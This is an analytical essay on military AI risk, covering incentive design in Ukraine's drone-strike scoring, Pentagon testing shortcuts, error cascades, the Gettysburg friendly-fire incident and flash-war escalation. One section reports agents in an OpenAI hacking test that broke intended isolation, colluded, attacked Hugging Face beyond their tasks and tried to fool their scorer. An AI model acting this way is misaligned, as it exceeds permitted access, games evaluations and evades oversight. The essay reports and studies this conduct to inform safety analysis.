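Fedorov says that the videos of verified strikes also form a combat dataset within DELTA, and that Ukraine and its partners train AI models on it. In 2026 the defence ministry opened a training platform, Avengers Labs, which draws most of its data from DELTA. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports, citing the ministry, that a system trained on this data analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70 per cent of enemy targets. The models can correct a drone's path after an operator has marked a target, and can also let a drone search a defined area and detect targets by itself.

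The points awarded for each type of target could influence what the software learns. If strikes on infantry earn the most points, crews will film more infantry. A pilot who recognises a tractor in time and turns away has no strike to upload, so the scheme adds no example of a harmless vehicle that looked like a target. A model trained mostly on successful strikes could then learn much more about tanks than about tractors.

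How far this happens is unknown. *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, and these may include many harmless objects. Engineers can also add such images deliberately. There is also no public sign that they use the points themselves as a reward in training. If they did, the price table would become the software's proxy objective.

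### A tactic that wins every week

Frequent measurement is biased towards tactics whose harmful effects are rare. Suppose drone units near a neutral country's border can use either of two tactics. Tactic A earns 40 points a week but has a 2 per cent chance each week of causing a serious cross-border incident, such as a strike on a village in the neutral country. Tactic B earns 30 points a week and has a 0.1 per cent weekly chance of causing such an incident.

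If the weekly chance *p* stays the same and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* weeks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|
| Points per week | 40 | 30 |
| Weekly chance of an incident | 2% | 0.1% |
| Points over 26 weeks | 1,040 | 780 |
| Chance of an incident within 26 weeks | 41% | 2.6% |

A ministry that ranks tactics by weekly points will always choose A. Monthly reviews would not help much, since a unit using A has a 92 per cent chance of getting through four weeks without an incident. A looks better and just as safe for most of the half-year.

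Choosing A implies that an incident counts as a very small loss. A earns 10 more points a week but raises the risk of an incident by 1.9 percentage points, so it is the better tactic only if the loss from an incident is less than 10 / 0.019, or about 526 points. That is roughly $60,000 at the National Guard's exchange rate. A government that feared war with its neighbour would put the loss far higher.

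The risk grows as more units copy A. If ten units adopt it, the chance that at least one causes an incident within 26 weeks exceeds 99 per cent. Ukraine's multiplier for new methods is meant to find effective tactics and spread them quickly, and it would spread a tactic like A as readily as a harmless one.

The ministry could correct the score by subtracting a penalty for expected incidents. If each incident counted for 5,000 points, A would lose 100 points a week and B five, leaving A at −60 and B at 25. But the ministry would first have to know A's 2 per cent weekly risk of an incident, which it can't learn from a few weeks of results.

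### Jamming and the operator's link

Jamming gives designers a reason to take the operator out of the last part of a flight. Suppose jamming cuts the radio link on six flights out of ten before the drone reaches its target. A drone that needs its pilot throughout can then succeed at most four times in ten. If target lock raises the success rate from four in ten to eight in ten, the unit earns twice as many points with the same number of drones. Units will order that model, and its manufacturer will get the money to build more.

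The enemy can respond by jamming farther from the target, so that the link fails before the pilot has marked it. The next improvement is software that finds the target itself. Each step shortens the part of the flight in which a person can cancel the attack. A score based on hits doesn't reflect this loss, because a cancelled attack gets no points even when cancelling was right.

Designers can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot connected and which the enemy cannot jam, as a Ukrainian battalion commander explained to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But the cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, so a long-range drone still needs a radio link or onboard guidance. Jamming therefore makes it harder to keep a person connected, and a unit that earns its equipment through hits has to bear that burden itself.

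### Testing at wartime speed

The United States has begun to treat delay as a danger even though it is not fighting a war on Ukraine's scale. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls an "AI-first" agenda, to be carried out at wartime speed. In the main one, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system behaves as its designers intend. Hegseth could have meant that or agreement between offices, but he put speed first in either case.

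The U.S. Defense Department's AI strategy requires the leaders of its seven priority projects to demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Monthly demonstrations favour features that officials can see working over further testing for rare failures, which gives leaders little to show if it finds none.

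Hegseth also said that the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he set up a team that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Pentagon had already cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office in 2025.

A memorandum from autumn 2026 applies the same idea to weapons and jammers that stop drones, whether or not they use AI, according to a Pentagon announcement reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Officials who approve such systems must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data where relevant. If they do not act within 30 days, the unit that made the request notifies the Secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The armed services may not repeat a weapons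 safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

Officials who refuse a request must give their reasons in writing to a central task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected guidance of 5 November also requires them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Neither account mentions a matching duty to record the risk of approving too soon, so an official who wants to avoid trouble will tend to approve.

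The memo has real arguments in its favour. Drones have repeatedly intruded over American bases, and a counter-drone system cannot protect a base while it waits months for a radio frequency. Repeating an identical safety review wastes time. The memo also states that it does not authorise violations of law or compromises to public safety, and it allows interim approvals only when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable.

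The usefulness of a past review depends largely on what officials accept as the same use. A review passed in a desert would give them little evidence of how often the same system might fire at an airliner beside a busy civilian airport.

### Rivals who are nearly level

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure to skip precautions when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

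The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by going just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore stay behind as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to:

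*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 under full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

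Better information can therefore make the race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are almost level have the most reason to cut precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding more teams often increases the danger.

War pushes enmity towards its maximum, but in other ways it does not fit the model well. The model has one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas an army fields many systems over years and can repair its mistakes. Most weapon failures also hurt the side that fields the weapons or the people nearby, so a reckless army suffers much of the harm itself. The model applies better to failures that could draw both sides into a larger war, because each side then suffers only part of the harm caused by its own haste.

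The model also assumes that a lead decides the outcome. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes this for AI in general. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safeguards permanently for a lead that lasts only months. A commander might answer that a lead of a few months can decide a battle.

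### Three hypotheses about smaller wars

Most research on war and advanced AI concerns conflict between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look instead at civil wars, proxy wars and wars in which at least one side is not a great power, a category that includes Ukraine. They propose three ways in which such wars could increase the harm from losing control of advanced AI:

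- Time pressure and scarce resources may lead a government to deploy a system before anyone has made it safe enough. This assumes that safety costs speed or capability, and that leaders fear defeat more than an unreliable system.
- A state worn down by a long war may give AI systems access to secret information, authority to issue commands or freedom to act without approval, because it lacks the people to do the work. The danger would be smaller, or could even reverse, if the systems helped officials supervise decisions and did not replace them.
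- Faults may be harder to find and stop in a war zone. Many systems from different makers interact there, inspectors can't get in, and nobody may have clear authority to shut a system down. Satellite images and AI monitoring could partly make up for this.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper. They found little direct historical or empirical evidence of how conflict affects loss of control, and they decline to estimate the risk because numbers would suggest false precision. All three hypotheses depend on smaller powers obtaining AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. They consider the subject a priority for further research.

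Of the hypotheses, the first has the most support from current events, but only for its first step. The Pentagon's memoranda and Ukraine's procurement both show governments trying hard to avoid delay. Neither shows that the resulting systems are harder to control. Kempkey and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that pursues hidden objectives, but the same haste could lead a military to deploy an ordinary target-recognition model before testing it in snow.

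### Production that serves output

Over a longer period, the people who run a war economy could lose control of it even if no weapon misfires. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a civilian version in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies hand more and more management to AI because automated firms outcompete the others. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, forming what he calls a "production web". Their boards no longer understand the business well enough to tell whether it serves anyone, and a company that slows down to find out loses its customers. Production keeps growing and eventually consumes resources that people need to survive.

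*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a more general reason why this could happen. States and economies serve people's interests partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can withdraw their cooperation. If AI does the work, that leverage weakens. In the autumn of 1918, for example, German sailors refused to sail for a last battle against the Royal Navy, and their mutiny grew into a revolution that brought down the Kaiser's government. With automated ships and factories, the government would have depended less on the cooperation of sailors and workers.

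Loss of control over a military supply chain might begin with sensible decisions. One program forecasts how many interceptors the army will fire and orders replacements. Another books factory time and buys explosives months ahead, and a third directs investment to the plants running closest to capacity. When the government considers a ceasefire, the forecasts show idle factories and cancelled contracts. Officials can still stop production, but the programs count every pause as a cost, and their data doesn't include the political aim of the war. If officials also depend on those forecasts to judge whether a ceasefire is affordable, a production system meant to serve government policy has begun to shape it.

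Critch's essay is a scenario, and the work by Kulveit and colleagues is an argument based on how institutions have behaved. Neither includes measurements of a war economy, and no war economy today comes close to what they describe. Ukrainian ministers still set the point values, and commanders still choose what to buy. Human-run arms industries already lobby for orders that their countries do not need, as they long have, and automation could remove some of the people able to resist that pressure.

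### Errors that combat does not reveal

Armies have good reasons to reject unreliable weapons. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that war may make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure can lose them a battle or end their careers. Combat also exposes unreliable weapons. A crew whose interceptors keep missing will complain, and a Ukrainian unit will buy something else from Brave1 Market, which offers more than 1,600 products and lets units leave reviews.

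Even obvious faults can take time to correct. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep, often exploded early and often failed to explode when it struck a ship. Crews reported the failures within weeks, but the navy's ordnance bureau at first blamed the crews. The navy did not fix the last major fault until the autumn of 1943, almost two years after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

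The torpedo's users could see that it had missed, but a strike on the wrong target may look like a success. If a drone hits a civilian van that its software has labelled a military truck, the video shows a burning vehicle, and an analyst who trusts the label may award the points. The strike is then recorded as evidence that the system works, and the video may enter the training data as another example of a truck. A second video can confirm that the target burned, but not that it was worth attacking or that the attack was lawful.

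Combat also tests a weapon only against the current enemy in the current place. If an air-defence program performs well over a front line with no civilian air traffic, that doesn't show it can recognise airliners. A unit may also not see the harm it causes, as when a strike near a border leads a neighbouring government to put its forces on alert. That harm doesn't change the unit's score, and the diplomats who deal with the consequences have no say in how points are awarded.

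Rare errors are the hardest to find because so many weeks pass without one. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a tactic's weekly chance of causing an incident is below 0.1 per cent, a ministry would need about 3,000 weeks of use without an incident. That would take one unit more than 57 years. Fifty units could do it in about 14 months if they all used the same software under similar conditions and reported every incident. But wartime developers may update the software many times in that period, and each significant update would weaken the earlier evidence.

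## How an error spreads through connected systems on one side

An unnoticed error in one system can become an input to others. Armed forces connect sensors, planning software and weapons so that a ship can fire at a missile that only an aircraft can detect. The same connections can carry a mistaken label from one radar to systems that cannot check it.

### One false track

Suppose a friendly drone returns to base with a broken transponder. A coastal radar detects it and starts a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and identity. This table follows the track through an imaginary network:

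| Time | System | Input | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Coastal radar | A small object flying low and fast | "Possible cruise missile, low confidence" |
| 2 s | Shared picture (the map all units see) | The radar's track | A red symbol with no confidence score |
| 4 s | Targeting program | The red symbol | An entry on the target list |
| 6 s | Weapon-assignment program | The target-list entry | An interceptor battery reserved for the target |
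| 9 s | Threat log | The reservation | "Confirmed threat" |

Nobody has confirmed the target, although the log entry implies that someone did. The log's designers chose that wording because they assumed that a battery would never be reserved for an unchecked target. Early-warning software at another airbase then evaluates the same object. It finds the track, the symbol, the target-list entry and the log entry, and counts them as four sources, although all four come from one radar reading.

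Counting one reading several times can cause a large error. If one in 100 such objects is a missile, the odds are 1 to 99. The radar is ten times as likely to report "possible cruise missile" for a real missile as for a friendly drone, so its report raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. Four independent reports of that quality would raise the odds to 10,000 to 99, or about 99 per cent. Software that counts one reading four times therefore reports 99 per cent when the right answer is 9 per cent. The interceptor battery in the earlier example had a firing threshold of 10 per cent when only local consequences were counted and 91 per cent when the risk of war was included. Under either setting, it would hold fire at the correct 9 per cent but fire at the mistaken 99 per cent.

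Engineers who combine sensor data have long called this problem double counting, and military data links have rules to reduce it. On Link 16, the network American and allied ships and aircraft use to share tracks, normally only the unit with the best data on an object reports it. But a rule about tracks does not cover a phrase in a log, or an AI agent's summary that no longer names the radar its information came from.

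### Tight coupling and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little time to pause and few substitutes when something fails. Eventually several small faults combine, and the effects spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

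He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. The "confirmed threat" entry is misleading in the same way, because it records that a step in the process took place and readers take it for a fact about the object.

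The false track would have been harmless if there had been more slack between detection and firing. If an officer reviewed the target list only once each morning, for example, the drone would have landed hours before anyone could fire at it. Air defence can't wait that long, because a real cruise missile may arrive within minutes. Perrow also doubted that extra safeguards would solve the problem, since each new alarm or backup can interact with the other parts of the system.

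Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, drew a more hopeful conclusion from organisations that run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control, nuclear power and American aircraft carriers, and developed what is known as high-reliability theory. They credit these safety records to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior people can stop an operation. In a well-known example, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the seaman the next day.

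In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found enough close calls to favour Perrow's theory, even though the weapons had never detonated by accident.

### The Gettysburg shoots down its own side's jet

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Everyone survived. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group, which Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked with drones and cruise missiles that night.

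Several systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, lists three that had known faults when the ship deployed:

- Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.
- Link 16 carries each aircraft's own report of its identity and position.
- Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.

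The IFF faults were intermittent, and the screens sometimes showed out-of-date replies, according to TWZ's account of the Navy's investigation, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

At the same time, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was malfunctioning, and the watch was changing in the cruiser's operations room. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When the jets appeared on screen as "unknown", the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

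TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was faulty, because information about the failures had not properly reached the people who needed it. This made the fault much more dangerous. The lack of a friendly reply is some evidence that an aircraft is hostile when IFF works, but means very little when it doesn't.

Some correct information may have existed but not reached others on the ship. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one operator had earlier received a valid friendly reply from the jet. He says another operator apparently recognised the jet's radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the ship's computers. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy published its findings. The Navy's public summary mentions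 neither event.

That summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors stepping in when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of tankers had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two, and the cruiser took no part in planning that night's air strikes.

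Accounts differ on whether equipment failure contributed. The Aviationist says no mechanical failure did, but the same article describes the IFF malfunction and says the Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system. TWZ quotes investigators who listed the condition of the IFF and data links among the circumstances of the captain's decision, which makes it hard to attribute that decision to human error alone.

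The captain still made the decision to fire, which investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. They also criticised crew members for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

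The strike group's lawyer noticed that a supposed missile now had a friendly "blue" track, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire. The cruiser had fired its two missiles about a minute apart, so the order came too late to save the second jet. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

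Both theories can explain the accident. In Perrow's, it happened because several faults coincided, none of which would probably have been enough alone. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. In high-reliability theory, the causes would be the missing joint training and the sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough. The finding that people had enough time favours high-reliability theory, because a very tightly coupled system would have left them none. But its remedy depends on joint training, which the demands of the deployment and a shortage of tankers had cut. A long war would often cut that training too.

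### Two errors or two thousand

A Navy officer told reporters that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF problem existed "across the board", according to TWZ. When many units run the same software, they can share a fault, so errors can occur in many of them at once even if the average number of errors stays the same.

Suppose an autonomous weapon makes 10⁻⁵ false engagements per hour, or one in every 100,000 hours. This rate is an assumption, because armed forces do not publish such figures. An army that runs 2,000 of these weapons for 100 hours accumulates 200,000 system-hours, so the expected number of false engagements is:

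2,000 × 100 × 10⁻⁵ = 2

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86

An error rate that looks negligible for one weapon can make a false engagement likely somewhere in the force. But the errors will usually be hours apart and in different places, so staff will have a chance to investigate one before the next occurs.

Now suppose that all 2,000 weapons run the same faulty recognition model. The model works perfectly until the enemy uses a particular kind of decoy, and then every weapon attacks something it shouldn't. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of meeting the decoy in any 100-hour period, the expected number of false engagements per period is still two, but they come in bursts of 2,000. Over a year of continuous operation, the chance of such a burst is about 8 per cent.

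A force with the shared fault would look safer for a long time. It would probably pass a 100-hour trial without an error, whereas the force with independent errors would probably have at least one. An average error rate doesn't distinguish between the two forces, so commanders also need to know which weapons share a model and what could make them all fail together. The other side may see a burst of mistaken strikes as a planned attack, even if it would have accepted a single strike as a mistake.

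Real errors also tend to come in groups when one mistaken belief covers several targets. The *Gettysburg* targeted three friendly jets that night, though it fired at only two. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at American F-15s over Kuwait and hit three of them, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. All the crews ejected safely. A pilot who decides that one aircraft in a formation is hostile will see the others as hostile too.

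A fault shared by many systems does not always make all of them fail. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea, but the IFF problem did not lead every one of them to shoot down a friendly aircraft. On the *Gettysburg*, the shootdown resulted from the IFF problem combined with the radar gaps, the crew's false belief and the captain's decision.

### When one error causes another

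The calculations above treat every error as a new event. In a connected network, one error can cause others, as when the false track produced a wrong target-list entry. If each error causes *R* further errors on average, the original causes *R*, those cause *R*², and so on. For *R* below 1, the expected total, including the original, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when *R* is 0.9, and 20 when *R* is 0.95. When *R* is 1 or more, the total has no finite limit. Some chains would still die out by chance, and in practice a chain also ends when someone disconnects the network or the weapons run out of ammunition.

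*R* depends on how many systems read each output and how often they act on a wrong one. Suppose three programs read every record, and each has a 30 per cent chance of turning a false record into a new error. *R* is 3 × 0.3, or 0.9. Connecting a fourth program raises it to 1.2, even though each program is as reliable as before. If better input checks halved the chance to 15 per cent, *R* would fall to 0.6 even with four programs, and the expected total would be 2.5 errors, including the first.

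Most of these errors would be wrong records rather than attacks. In reality, *R* also varies. It may fall once crews become suspicious of the data, and it may rise during a missile attack, when crews expect more missiles and have less time to check.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

The best-documented case of AI agents spreading an unauthorised activity among themselves is civilian. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test in which each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in one piece of software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, and their tasks did not include attacking Hugging Face.

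*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face. It was written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with help from the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack, even though their recorded reasoning showed they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

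The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. They were trying to get a passing score, and hundreds of agents began working together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Part of this effort was based on a false belief. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could already have passed. They shared this belief with newcomers, and it led hundreds of agents to work on a problem that did not exist.

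More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours of its first message. This looks like *R* was above 1, but the figures are not enough to estimate it because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Some agents had much more influence than others. One handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to that agent.

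Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post about the investigation, says that the main model was an unreleased OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The agents were therefore largely copies of one model facing similar tasks.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, although they describe those agents as often unreliable. The test also rewarded persistence in hacking, which most headquarters work would not. The clearest lesson for armed forces is that systems designed to be separate may not be independent. A planner who entered the tested agents into the earlier calculation would have treated them as separate systems because OpenAI had meant to separate them.

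*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, or unwanted cooperation. The Hugging Face attack fits collusion. The false track is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call network effects, and one of their case studies covers falsehoods and bias that spread as AI systems pass information along. This can happen without collusion if agents accept the information they receive.

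### The Pentagon's Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project that would connect many AI agents to military data. It is one of the seven priority projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy, and its first uses will involve military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Edwards (2026) writes in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Tucker (2026) notes persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

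Officials want to make agents available through a common network so that units do not each have to build their own tools. Engineers could then correct a fault for everyone at once, but the same fault could also reach the Pacific, Southern and European commands, which are all partners in the project. The published descriptions do not specify whether one agent will treat another's output as evidence, or whether each record will keep a link to its original source. The spread of errors depends more on those details than on the speed of any single agent.

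The Pentagon says that people will make every targeting decision and that it will test the network rigorously. But its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In such systems, an agent's output could trigger another system before a person has looked at it.

### When connection corrects an error

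Connecting systems can also prevent errors. In the *Gettysburg* case, a reliable data link would have carried the jets' identity to the cruiser, and Eyer believes a working Cooperative Engagement Capability would have ruled out the shootdown. In its new doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to compare target data from several platforms. Some targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public maps that would alert a person to anomalies.

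Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, propose that when a low-quality sensor detects something odd, software should immediately send a better sensor to check it. They also favour a mixture of specialised agents over one large model, which would make a shared fault less likely. Both work for Scale AI, which develops such systems for the Pentagon, so their claims need independent testing. The basic idea of sending a second sensor is still sound, because it adds new evidence.

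How much a second sensor helps depends on whether the two sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose each mistakes one friendly jet in 100 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will mistake the same jet only once in 10,000 times. If half of the first sensor's errors come from a problem that also affects the second, such as a faulty IFF feed, both will be wrong about once in 200 times. That is still half the error rate of a single sensor, but it is 50 times the rate the designers expected if they assumed the errors were independent.

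Requiring two sensors to agree also makes the defence miss more real missiles. If each sensor independently recognises 95 per cent of them, both will recognise the same missile only about 90 per cent of the time. The share of missiles that the defence fails to identify therefore roughly doubles, from 5 to 10 per cent.

A correction also has to reach everything the error reached. If the coastal radar reclassifies the drone as friendly after 12 seconds, the red symbol may disappear while the target-list entry and the "confirmed threat" remain. Designers can prevent this by linking every record to the reading it came from and making the record expire when that reading changes. People also have difficulty getting a correction to everyone who received the error. Among OpenAI's agents, at least one recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage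 quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, but about 700 others carried on.

The US Army is adding connections more slowly in its cyber operations. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that a person was still in the loop for all of its AI agents' work and that human teams checked in with the agents daily (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). The command plans to let agents do more on their own as they prove reliable. Once they act on their own between daily checks, an error made just after one check could spread for almost 24 hours before the next.

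## How automated responses on opposing sides can escalate

Engineers can trace an error through their own side's network and change whatever passed it on, but they can't do this when the next system in the chain belongs to the enemy. The extreme case would be a flash war, in which a false alarm or minor attack sets off one automated response after another on both sides. No such war has taken place, so concern about one is based on argument, simple models and comparison with financial markets.

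### Two systems that nobody can test together

An army can test its interceptors against its own drones but not against the software its opponent will use. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that rivals have good reason to keep their algorithms secret, because anyone who can predict how a system will react can exploit it. For example, if an enemy knows that an interceptor battery fires at everything above a certain speed, it can send cheap decoys until the battery is empty. Secrecy prevents this, but as a result the two sides' systems first interact in a real crisis.

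In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two swarms of armed drones close together while each government thinks war could break out. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start an exchange of fire.

An exchange could also start without any sensor error. Suppose one swarm turns sharply to avoid a collision. The other side's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack run and spreads its own drones out, which the first swarm's software classifies as preparation for an attack. Each system is now reacting to behavior it caused, although both may have passed every test their makers gave them.

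Altmann and Sauer say that nobody can foresee every outcome of an encounter between opposing autonomous weapons. That is true, but engineers can run their software against many simulated opponents and remove the worst escalation loops they find. These tests cannot cover an enemy that has recently changed its software. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that their argument applies only when both sides have such weapons.

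Armed forces may accept the risk because they expect the slower side to lose. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only when events moved faster than humans could react. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions, according to Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018).

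A harmless loop of this kind occurred on Amazon in April 2011, when two booksellers let software price their copies of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's, according to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*. Although the second program always slightly undercut the first, each full cycle multiplied the price by 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.27. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $23.6 million after 55 cycles, which is roughly the price the textbook reached, without anyone buying a copy at that price, before one of the sellers stepped in.

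### The Flash Crash of 2010

A flash war is usually compared to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 e-minis, contracts whose value follows the American stock market. According to the regulators' report that September, the program was set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

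High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The sale took 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken about five hours. As prices fell, many other traders withdrew, which left fewer buyers. Trading in e-minis then stopped automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

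The causes of the crash remain disputed. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. A senior official at the futures regulator said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance in orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre concludes that the crash probably had several causes, but that automated trading at least made it worse.

The comparison with war holds in important ways. The firms kept their algorithms secret, and none could have found the danger by testing only its own program. People were formally in charge but could not follow events. If the trader did manipulate the market, that is another similarity, because an enemy would also try to provoke automated systems.

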